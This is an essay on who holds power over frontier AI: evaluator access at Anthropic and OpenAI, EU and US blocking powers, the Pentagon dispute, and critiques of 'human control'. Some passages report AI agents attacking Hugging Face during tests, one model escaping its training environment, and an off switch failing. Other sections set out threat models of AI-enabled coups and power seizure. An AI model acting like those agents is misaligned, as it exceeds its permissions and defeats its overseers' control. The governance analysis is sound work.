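Machines have destroyed many kinds of work, and people have usually ended up richer, which seems to count against the worry that people will lose leverage as AI replaces their labor. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to others, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all cognitive work. That is a real difference, but its effect depends largely on how complete the replacement is. A few hundred train drivers can stop a railway, so people could keep some leverage for as long as essential work needed some of them, although only those workers would have it.

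Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, as plantation slavery shows. Yet many democracies look after pensioners, who do little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues can accept the example of slavery, since they claim only that institutions have served people fairly well, and never automatically. Pensioners are harder for them to explain. They could say that workers, who can still put pressure on the state, protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners also vote, and that alone makes politicians fear them. The vote may therefore protect people more on its own than the argument allows, at least where governments count votes honestly and obey the result.

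If so, people might protect their position while they still have leverage, for example by taxing AI profits, giving every citizen shares in the companies, or writing a basic income into the constitution. Di Nucci might add that a society which can take a task back has only delegated it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that such measures depend on a state which is itself changing, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who don't. This answer is strong against safeguards that a parliament has to renew every year, but weaker against ones set up early and hard to undo. Countries have also restricted child labour and pollution despite competition.

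Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so taking work back may become difficult even before AI can do it well. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process, and they call for ways of estimating how far it has gone. Their case rests largely on incentives and historical examples, so it is a good reason to start measuring the process but a poor basis for predicting its timing.

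Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to ensure that AIs use their economic and political weight on people's behalf. A company's loyal AI pursues the company's profits, and a ministry's loyal AI pursues the ministry's aims, including any that already serve the public badly. But if these AIs stayed loyal, company owners and ministers would still be deciding what happened, and they would have gained much of the influence that everyone else had lost.

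## Who holds which powers over frontier AI

Company owners, ministers, engineers, inspectors and customers hold different powers over AI. For a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), these include the power to start the work, shape it, inspect it and stop it. As of December 2026, the leaders of a few companies can do all four with their own systems. Outsiders gained much better access for inspection during the autumn, but very few of them can stop the work.

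### Technical and institutional control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control over AI. *Technical control* means that people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. *Institutional control* means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be done. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to shut down a system has no effect if the system can resist it. Technical control doesn't guarantee institutional control, however. The hospital's supply manager can halt her agent within a minute, but she may never do it if she would lose her job over a day of missed deliveries.

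OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal training and security tests. Engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI could presumably have halted the tests during those two months, but the people who could have ordered it did not know they had a reason to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. The first is who inside the organisation can refuse, and who is accountable if the organisation goes ahead. The second is who checks the decision from outside, and what that person can do if they disagree. The third is what happens once AI builds new AI too fast for anyone to check.

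They accept an answer only if it passes four tests. It must name the person responsible for the decision, because nobody can later question a committee or a job title about an approval. It must give the date the arrangement began or will begin. It must include a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. And it must identify a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or state that neither has happened.

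The main advantage of these tests is that they are hard to pass with a press release alone. But the test of the stop is weaker than it looks, because a drill can show that a stop works but not that anyone would use it when it costs a year's revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves give the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

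The demand for a name could also backfire. A surgeon whose death rate is public can improve it by turning away the sickest patients, and an executive who expects blame may likewise choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision by what its owner knew at the time, which they admit reduces the problem without removing it. Their evidence is a list of fifty older arrangements, from football referees to quarantine. They picked these as illustrations, so the list can't show how often such rules fail. (Three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.)

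### Executives, boards, shareholders and staff

Executives decide when to train a model, what to train it for and whether to release it. They can also order a pause or delay, which is the kind of stop companies have actually used. Examples are OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's decision, reported by Landymore, to delay its next model.

On paper, boards have authority over executives. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and will receive an outside evaluator's unredacted findings. But the authority OpenAI described in 2024 concerns releases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal training and testing.

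Shareholders can vote, sell or refuse to put in more money. At Anthropic they are meant to have less say than usual over the board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a group of trustees with no financial stake who would eventually choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic has since filed for a public share sale, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), and completed it in November. Investors may influence the pace of development more through what the company has already promised to spend than through votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in eleven months Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing, much of it for years ahead. Anthropic could still pause, but these commitments would make a long pause very expensive.

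The staff who do the work at AI labs often see trouble first. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, stayed, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Both could warn the public, but someone with more authority would have to act on the warning to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the whole factory and nobody may punish them for it. Researchers would probably have more power acting together than alone, for as long as the labs need them.

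### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto any of these, but it can require redactions in categories it set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Donors fund METR, though AI companies have also given it access and free use of their models.

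On 5 November, METR published its first results, from a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to describe what the redactions affected. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

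The access still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which nobody outside could have found. The public version, released in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

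The numerical difference is small, but the public wording sounded more certain than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### The evaluators inside OpenAI

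Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same "employee level" access, but OpenAI's first programme is narrower, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four are good choices with valuable work to do, but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

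METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives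 and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will get the full report.

According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

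Apollo used its right to speak within three weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the team may be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models would act against people or whether its safeguards would detect this, a risk described in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Apollo had not had the right to explain the limits on its work, a thin assessment could have passed for a thorough one.

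None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a training run or a release. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Rosenbacke and colleagues find that it lacks three features of bank supervision. A bank can't stop its supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate by known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The difference in pay is smaller than they suggest, since METR is funded by donations and Transluce accepts no fee, but the other two differences are as large as they say.

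Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would let an outside supervisor halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a closed environment. New York's banks had a similar arrangement long before the law required supervision, when their clearing house examined its members and could expel them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a lab could leave the contract if a halt would set it back by years. An evaluator with the power to halt work might also get less candour from the engineers it works alongside, who for now have little to fear from talking to METR.

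### Anthropic and the four tests

Anthropic has disclosed enough for us to try the tests on it. For powers inside the company, Dario Amodei's announcement of a delay to the next model provides a name, a date, a number and an example of someone using a stop. But because the chief executive was announcing his own company's restraint, we learn little about who can refuse, or whether anyone at Anthropic could have imposed the delay if he had wanted to start in November.

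The outside check has a date, 15 October, and a named organisation, METR, though the test requires a named person. It also has a number, six staff, but that is the size of the team. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want to know how many decisions METR challenged and how many changed as a result. METR's public disagreement about the July threshold counts as a challenge, but it came too late to affect any decision made in July. METR also has no power to stop anything, so the answer fails the last test unless Anthropic says plainly that its evaluators lack that power.

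For AI that builds AI, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold and a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build later ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The second figure might look bad for Anthropic, because METR published its review 113 days after 15 July, about eight times as long as the wait. The comparison is a little unfair, because the report METR was reviewing appeared only in August and METR got its new access only in October. A team already inside the company could work much faster. Still, even if a proper outside review took only a month, the 14-day wait would end before the review was half done.

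### What governments can block

The European Commission has more power than any evaluator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it withdraw or recall a model that is already on sale.

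These powers cover models on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over the summer's escapes from test environments, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The argument may soon matter, because Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

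In the United States three proposals before Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models. None of them is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much shaping power they add to the stop:

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could refuse a model without having written down what it would accept.
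- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

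Companies also want to help write these rules. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden much state law.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A customer and its supplier can also disagree over who decides how a model is used. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department, which was already using Claude, insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It did not want its AI in weapons "without humans in the loop", a phrase quoted in Giesea's *Is human control over AI even possible?*. Amodei argued in a public statement on 26 February that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department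 answered that the law and the chain of command set the limits on what soldiers do, and that a contractor should have no veto over military operations.

Anthropic claimed the right to set the terms on which it supplied its product, and the department claimed the right to decide how to use the tools it paid for. Both could say they were defending human control. Anthropic wanted a person to make the decision before a weapon fired, while the department wanted military decisions to stay with officials who answer to an elected president rather than with software executives. But if Anthropic prevailed, people nobody had elected would have written a rule of war for the country's armed forces. If the department prevailed, its officials could leave the firing to a machine whenever the law allowed it, and the department's own directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force.

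On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether a supplier may set such terms. By the autumn Anthropic had nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

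Anthropic's refusal restricted what the department did with Claude, but the department could use another supplier's AI instead. The government didn't need to force Anthropic to do anything, because it could penalize the company for refusing. The next company that considers refusing will have noticed this.

### Users, voters and the table of powers

Most users have much less leverage over a lab than the Defense Department does. They can give a model instructions, ignore its answers or cancel a subscription. Hospitals and banks that buy for thousands of people have more leverage, and Rosenbacke and colleagues hope these buyers will favour labs that can say who checked a system and who could have stopped it. That would reward such labs without a new law, but only if buyers ask for this information, and a hospital that already depends on a model may prefer not to.

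The public has even less direct power. Microsoft let people comment on its draft code of conduct for six weeks, which gave them a small say in shaping its models. Otherwise, the public acts through elected governments or by buying shares.

The table describes Anthropic and OpenAI unless it names another organisation.

| Who | Start | Shape | Inspect | Stop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for their own company's work | Landymore; Rosenbacke and colleagues |
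| Boards | Through the executives | Through the executives | OpenAI's safety committee gets Transluce's full report | OpenAI's can delay a release | Transluce; OpenAI's 2024 update |
| Shareholders | By providing money | By voting and lobbying management | Published documents | By refusing further money | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Staff | On executives' orders | In their daily work | Yes, within their jobs | Can warn or resign | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
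| Embedded evaluators | No | Only by persuasion | Broadly at Anthropic, within set limits at OpenAI | No | EconoTimes; Transluce; Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Users and business customers | No | Through instructions and contract terms | Their own use | Their own use | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| European Commission | No | By demanding changes | Yes | Can restrict sale in the EU | The Next Web; AI Act, Article 93 |
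| US federal government | No | As a large customer | Companies have pledged to work with outside evaluators | Three proposals would allow it; none is law | Anthropic; Transformer |
| The public | No | Comments on Microsoft's draft code | Published reports | Only through governments | Rosenbacke and colleagues |

Nearly all the powers outsiders have to stop a model depend on the company selling it. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, and a hospital can decline to buy it. But if a company trains a model and uses it only for its own research, including research on the next model, the power to stop it lies almost entirely with the company's executives. Evaluators may see such a model, as Transluce will at OpenAI, but Transluce's agreement bars it from telling the public what it finds.

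## The argument that "human control" hides who holds power

The table of powers over frontier AI has rows for executives, evaluators and governments, but none for "humans". If AI is under human control, some of those people control it and others don't. Several critics think that talk of "human control" draws attention away from this, and that people can use the phrase to avoid saying who would have the power. They are less concerned that the phrase has many meanings, since a careful speaker could specify which one they meant.

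### The argument in four steps

The critics put the complaint in different ways, but the argument behind it runs roughly as follows.

1. Control always has a particular holder, some person or group who gets to decide.
2. The word "humans" does not pick out any particular holder.
3. People's interests differ, so it matters to them who the holder is.
4. People who want different holders can therefore all agree to "human control", because it leaves out the point they would dispute.

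If this is right, the public cannot learn from a promise to keep AI under human control who will have power over them. Whoever already has that power can support the promise without giving any of it up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that AI systems "remain under direct human control", and proposes to make that control meaningful by giving them fiduciary duties like those of a professional adviser, including "loyalty to human interests". But an adviser owes loyalty to a particular client. A lawyer in a bitter divorce can't be loyal to both spouses, because much of what one gains the other loses. An AI system with fiduciary duties would also need a client. The obvious candidate is its operator, in which case the system would be loyal to the operator's interests rather than to human interests in general.

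The first step is too strong. Chin and colleagues count loose groups as possible controllers, such as Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a circle of mathematicians that formed in France in the 1930s to make modern mathematics more rigorous and abstract. The members criticised every draft together and were united by a shared ideal of what mathematics should be. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, goes further in an essay for the Internet Governance Project. He regards the way languages, laws and prices coordinate people as a kind of human control, although it is "not in the direct control of any one of us". When flour gets more expensive, for example, bakers bake less and shoppers buy something else without anyone ordering them to.

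But control that is spread among many people is still divided in a particular way. A shopper with £100, for example, has more influence on what bakers bake than a shopper with £1. So the critics can replace "has a particular holder" with "is divided among people in a particular way", and their argument still holds, because the word "humans" doesn't describe the division either.

The second step is true but less damaging than it looks. An inspector can check that a ward has a nurse on duty at night, even though the rule doesn't say which nurse. "AI must stay under human control" could likewise mean that at least one person must be able to decide, or it could mean that everybody must have a share in deciding. A politician who uses the phrase may sound as if he is promising everybody a share, while an engineer who makes an off switch work has ensured only that somebody can turn the AI off.

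On the third step, *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes in a footnote between a cruel dictator's loss of control over society and the loss of democratic human control. Suppose that AI systems take power in two countries of ten million people each, one where a dictator and his circle made all the decisions and one where the citizens elected their government. Humans have lost control of both countries, but in the dictatorship only a few dozen people had any say to lose. Anyone who thinks the democracy's loss is worse, as most people presumably would, cares about something besides whether humans are in control.

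However, nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, even if they want different things from AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doesn't think this view is common. The power to prevent a catastrophe therefore serves a shared interest in a way that the power to shape AI does not. People may still disagree about using the power to prevent a catastrophe. A halt to AI development would hurt a patient waiting for a new drug, but might benefit a shareholder in the second-place AI company.

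The fourth step is a claim about why people agree, so it needs evidence, and the debate over online privacy offers some. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites Waldman, a scholar who looked at more than fifteen hearings before the US Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020. Technology executives presented privacy as users' control over their data "every time". It is hard to oppose giving users control, and under that definition a company can go on collecting data as long as users click to agree. In Waldman's view, companies used vague statements of shared value to redefine privacy while their business carried on as before. This is one scholar's reading of one industry, but it shows how the fourth step could work.

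A more direct test would be to name who holds the control. Nearly everyone in Washington or Beijing would say that AI should stay under human control. Far fewer people across both cities would agree that it should stay under the control of any one of the US Defense Department, the Chinese Communist Party or OpenAI's board. There would still be a real, though limited, consensus if each person preferred even the holder they like least to no human holder at all. But if some of them would rather risk leaving a machine in control than live under the rival government, they never all agreed on human control.

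### Who gains when AI seems out of control

Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, apply the argument to stories in which nobody can control AI. They sort views of AI by two questions: whether people can control it, and whether it is neutral or has values built into it.

| | AI is value-free | AI is value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| People can control it | *Value-free instrumentalism*: AI is a neutral tool, and its effects depend on its use | *Value-laden critical theory*: people can control AI, and its design already favours some of them |
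| People can't control it | *Determinism*: AI develops by its own logic, whatever anyone wants | *Substantialism*: AI brings its own values, and nobody can keep them out |

Hipólito and Podosky argue for critical theory. They think AI seems uncontrollable to many people because someone else controls it, and that the danger comes from "entities whose motives may not align with public interest". For example, a job applicant rejected by a program can't argue with it, but the employer chose the program and could replace it.

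This fits the applicant's case well, but it fits less well when a developer fails to control its own system. In September 2026, OpenAI's executives could decide whether training continued, and they used that power after a model escaped from its training environment. For a time, though, they couldn't keep the model where they wanted it. Particular people held power over the model even though it was out of control in another respect, and neither description has to be a cover for the other.

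James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, made a more political case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in *Noema* in December 2025. He argues that warnings about superintelligence turn questions about accountability, jobs and democratic government into "abstract philosophical puzzles about consciousness and control". In his view, this makes the executives who give the warnings look like the only people fit to handle the danger, and makes handling it seem to require enormous capital and little regulation. Meanwhile, Amazon warehouse workers follow walking directions from handheld devices. He would rather people asked "who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build and sustain".

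His best evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman. The board had the formal authority to do so, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman soon got his job back, and directors who had opposed him resigned. Humans controlled OpenAI throughout that week, but anyone relying on the company's organization chart would have been wrong about which humans held power.

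O'Sullivan is less convincing about the warnings themselves. A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Some people who warn about AI also have little to gain, such as the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Teslo dislikes the future that many AI builders expect, but still concluded that their belief in it is sincere and not "marketing hype". When O'Sullivan wrote, he could treat AI that escapes its makers as a distraction from present harms. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and gone through government websites without anyone asking them to, so loss of control is now a present harm too.

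Other writers share his complaint about attention. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the possibility of AI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) adds that organisations use AI for their own purposes, and that discussions of ethics are sometimes a smokescreen for harmful business as usual. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) divides the field into people who fear an AI apocalypse, people who want to speed AI up, and scholars who study present harms. It argues that the stories these groups tell constrain what governments do.

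The two camps' remedies are more alike than their views. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Campaigners against superintelligence want both. He mostly adds suggestions about who could hold power. Citizens' assemblies could decide whether a city uses facial recognition, workers could take part in decisions about the software that manages them, and the public could own some of the computers. He says people can decide whether the police should use a model without understanding how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines.

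### "We never had control"

Other critics deny that anyone is in control, hidden or not. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the question at a summer school in Vienna. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2022) first asked whether "we" means all eight billion people, or the engineers, the business leaders or the users. He then asked what would happen today if people had to shut down every computer on the planet, which is the hospital manager's problem with her switch on a global scale.

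His own view is that technology evolves without anyone designing its course. He borrows an analogy from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders copy other boats, but a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. In that sense, "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Users similarly determine which AI products survive, but they aren't in control either, because the products change them. A program that filters the news can make its readers more predictable, which makes its predictions about them more accurate. *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay by Lee, describes people as "the agents of mutation" in this process, with much less control over its outcome than they think.

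If Lee is right that neither engineers nor executives nor users determine how AI turns out, the argument that "human control" hides who holds power faces a serious problem, because there is no holder to expose. Hipólito and Podosky say that AI remains subject to control. They and Lee can both be right if Hipólito and Podosky mean particular decisions, such as an executive's decision whether to start a training run, and Lee means wider outcomes that nobody decided on, such as students in a hundred countries writing their essays with chatbots.

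Evolution also leaves more room for control than Lee's image suggests. A dog breeder gets much of what she wants over the generations by choosing which dogs have puppies, even though she doesn't design them. Governments can similarly change the conditions that determine which technologies survive. Leaded petrol sold well for decades until they banned it. Mueller calls such collective interventions "third-order control", and he acknowledges how indirect they are and how much ignorance and self-interest limit them.

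Lee illustrates Alain's remark with the *Vasa*, a Swedish warship that sank on its first voyage in 1628. Before it sailed, thirty sailors ran back and forth across the deck to test its stability, and an admiral stopped the test because the ship was rolling so badly. The design failed at sea, but people in the harbour already had the information and the authority to stop the ship from sailing.

Mueller would agree about the people in the harbour. He writes, "Always look for the human(s) behind the machine", which is hard to fault as advice on responsibility. He also holds that AI can never struggle with people for control, because machines are not alive and have no purposes of their own. But people can lose the power to stop a machine that has no purposes, such as the runaway high-speed train to which he compares an out-of-control killer drone. He points to the off switch too, but one reportedly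 failed at OpenAI in September.

### AI that obeys too few people

Most plans for safe AI aim to make systems obey. Some critics see danger in that obedience, because rulers have always needed help from people who could refuse, and obedient AI would not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, identify three ways in which AI could let a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or ministry then installs in good faith. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

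A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the need for human help has protected against coups. Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 people, and that each of them, independently, has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters pick friends who won't talk, and one refusal tends to encourage another. But a plot that needs very few people has far fewer points at which someone could refuse or expose it.

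The AI in such a coup would be doing what its controllers wanted, and would stop if they told it to. An inspector looking only for systems that had escaped human control would find nothing wrong. This makes a coup the best example for the argument that "human control" hides who holds power, because a government could be overthrown while the AI remained under human control throughout.

Power can concentrate without anyone planning a coup. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi that a small elite could gain de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions through more gradual changes. She is hopeful about some remedies, such as ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI, and points out that people have thought about checks and balances for centuries.

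Controllable AI may favour central power in general. A developer can copy a system, run the same test on it a thousand times and retrain it until it behaves, which no employer or police chief can do with staff. Training the best models is also very expensive, and whoever has the most money can buy the most computing power, and so the largest supply of obedient labour. But running a trained model costs far less than training it, so skills that only the rich could once hire may become cheap for everyone. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" that will help whoever uses it, including people who want more democracy.

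That is true of AI as a tool, but the people who use it don't start with equal power. If AI made the police and the protesters each ten times as effective, the protesters could still be worse off, because their protection had been that some of the police might refuse to act. The balance of power would depend on choices about access and loyalty that developers and governments are making now.

### If superintelligence absorbs power

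The argument so far assumes that somebody will end up with the power, but Aguirre thinks that with superintelligence nobody would. Those who race to build it want to decide who gets access, but he thinks no human institution could reliably control it. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* (2025), introducing his *Control Inversion*, called it a dangerous assumption that the first country or company to build superintelligence would gain unprecedented power. According to the newsletter, the system would instead absorb power from its creators.

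A tool gives power to its owner, who decides what to do with it. Aguirre's slow chief executive owns her company in the same sense, but more and more of its decisions happen without her. He adds that controlling a superintelligence would be a contest with a faster and better strategist, and that competition would push its owners to delegate even decisions they could have kept. Winning the race would determine only who released the superintelligence. If so, the United States and China would be competing for power that neither could keep, and both might do better to stop once they understood this.

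Much depends on how long the absorbing takes. A group that had effective control for a single year could cancel elections and arrest its opponents, even if it lost power later. The argument also applies only to superintelligence. Less capable AI does give its owners power, and Aguirre doesn't deny this. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he discusses how AI races can concentrate power, and argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with legal liability and limits on access. But the critics' question still applies to such tools, because it matters more who has them the better they work, and somebody would have to decide who is denied access.

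Somebody would also have to decide to give up control. One of Teslo's acquaintances, who builds AI at a large lab, told her that once superintelligence exists he can see no future except rule by an AI that people hope is benevolent. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but others in San Francisco do favour such a "handover", and Teslo asks how most of humanity would get to consent to it. Whoever switched on such a system would exercise more control than any government has had, even if no person had control afterwards.

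### The case for a bare minimum

Another reply is that "human control" deliberately leaves open which humans hold it. Bales distinguishes three things that people could suffer if AI took power. *Domination* is illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to make a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation, whether through democratic decisions or "the dictatorial whims of a single human". On this reading, human control is a low standard, met as long as some humans, whoever they are, can still correct what happens.

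People who defend this minimum think it has to come before any sharing of power. If a ship's wheel is no longer connected to the rudder, the passengers gain nothing by agreeing on who should steer. A bad human ruler also leaves some hope, because he may change his mind, fall out with his generals or die. The subjects of Bales's dictator had no say in anything, but their children might have had one, and an AI takeover could remove that chance.

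But this advantage of human rulers could shrink if a dictator governed through AI systems that never defected and kept following his instructions after his death. Although a human would be in control at first, his subjects would have little more hope of correcting anything than if the AI had seized power.

The minimum is also less precise than it appears, because Bales treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree. One engineer who could still alter one setting would give "some humans" some influence. To say how much influence is enough, defenders of the minimum would have to say what the humans must be able to correct, and that is hard to do in any detail without saying which humans. The minimum also falls far short of what OpenAI's talk of control over the future suggests, since it could be met by one person somewhere who could still intervene.

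### Which problem comes first

Some people want to secure control over AI first and argue about sharing it afterwards. Their opponents fear that by then it will be too late, because whoever secures control will already hold the power. A company that learns to control very capable AI will have done so on its own systems, with its own staff holding the passwords and its own document setting out the AI's values. It could share that power later, but it would no longer need anything from the people asking it to.

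A person can have power over others without disempowering them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The worry about AI is that whoever holds power would be like a coach who appointed herself and whom the team couldn't replace.

An example with invented figures shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose one plan puts all the effort into technical control. It has a 90 per cent chance of securing control and, if it succeeds, a 50 per cent chance that the people in control will be accountable to others. A second plan puts some of the effort into spreading power. It has a 70 per cent chance of securing control and, if it succeeds, a 70 per cent chance that the people in control will be accountable. Suppose also that accountable control scores 100 and losing control to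 AI scores 0.

If tyranny scores 40, because it is bad but people survive it, the first plan is better:

- Control first: 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 63
- Spread power as well: 0.7 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) = 57.4

If tyranny scores −50, because a permanent one would be worse than losing control to AI, the second plan is better:

- Control first: 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) = 22.5
- Spread power as well: 0.7 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50) = 38.5

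Two people could accept every probability here and still choose different plans.

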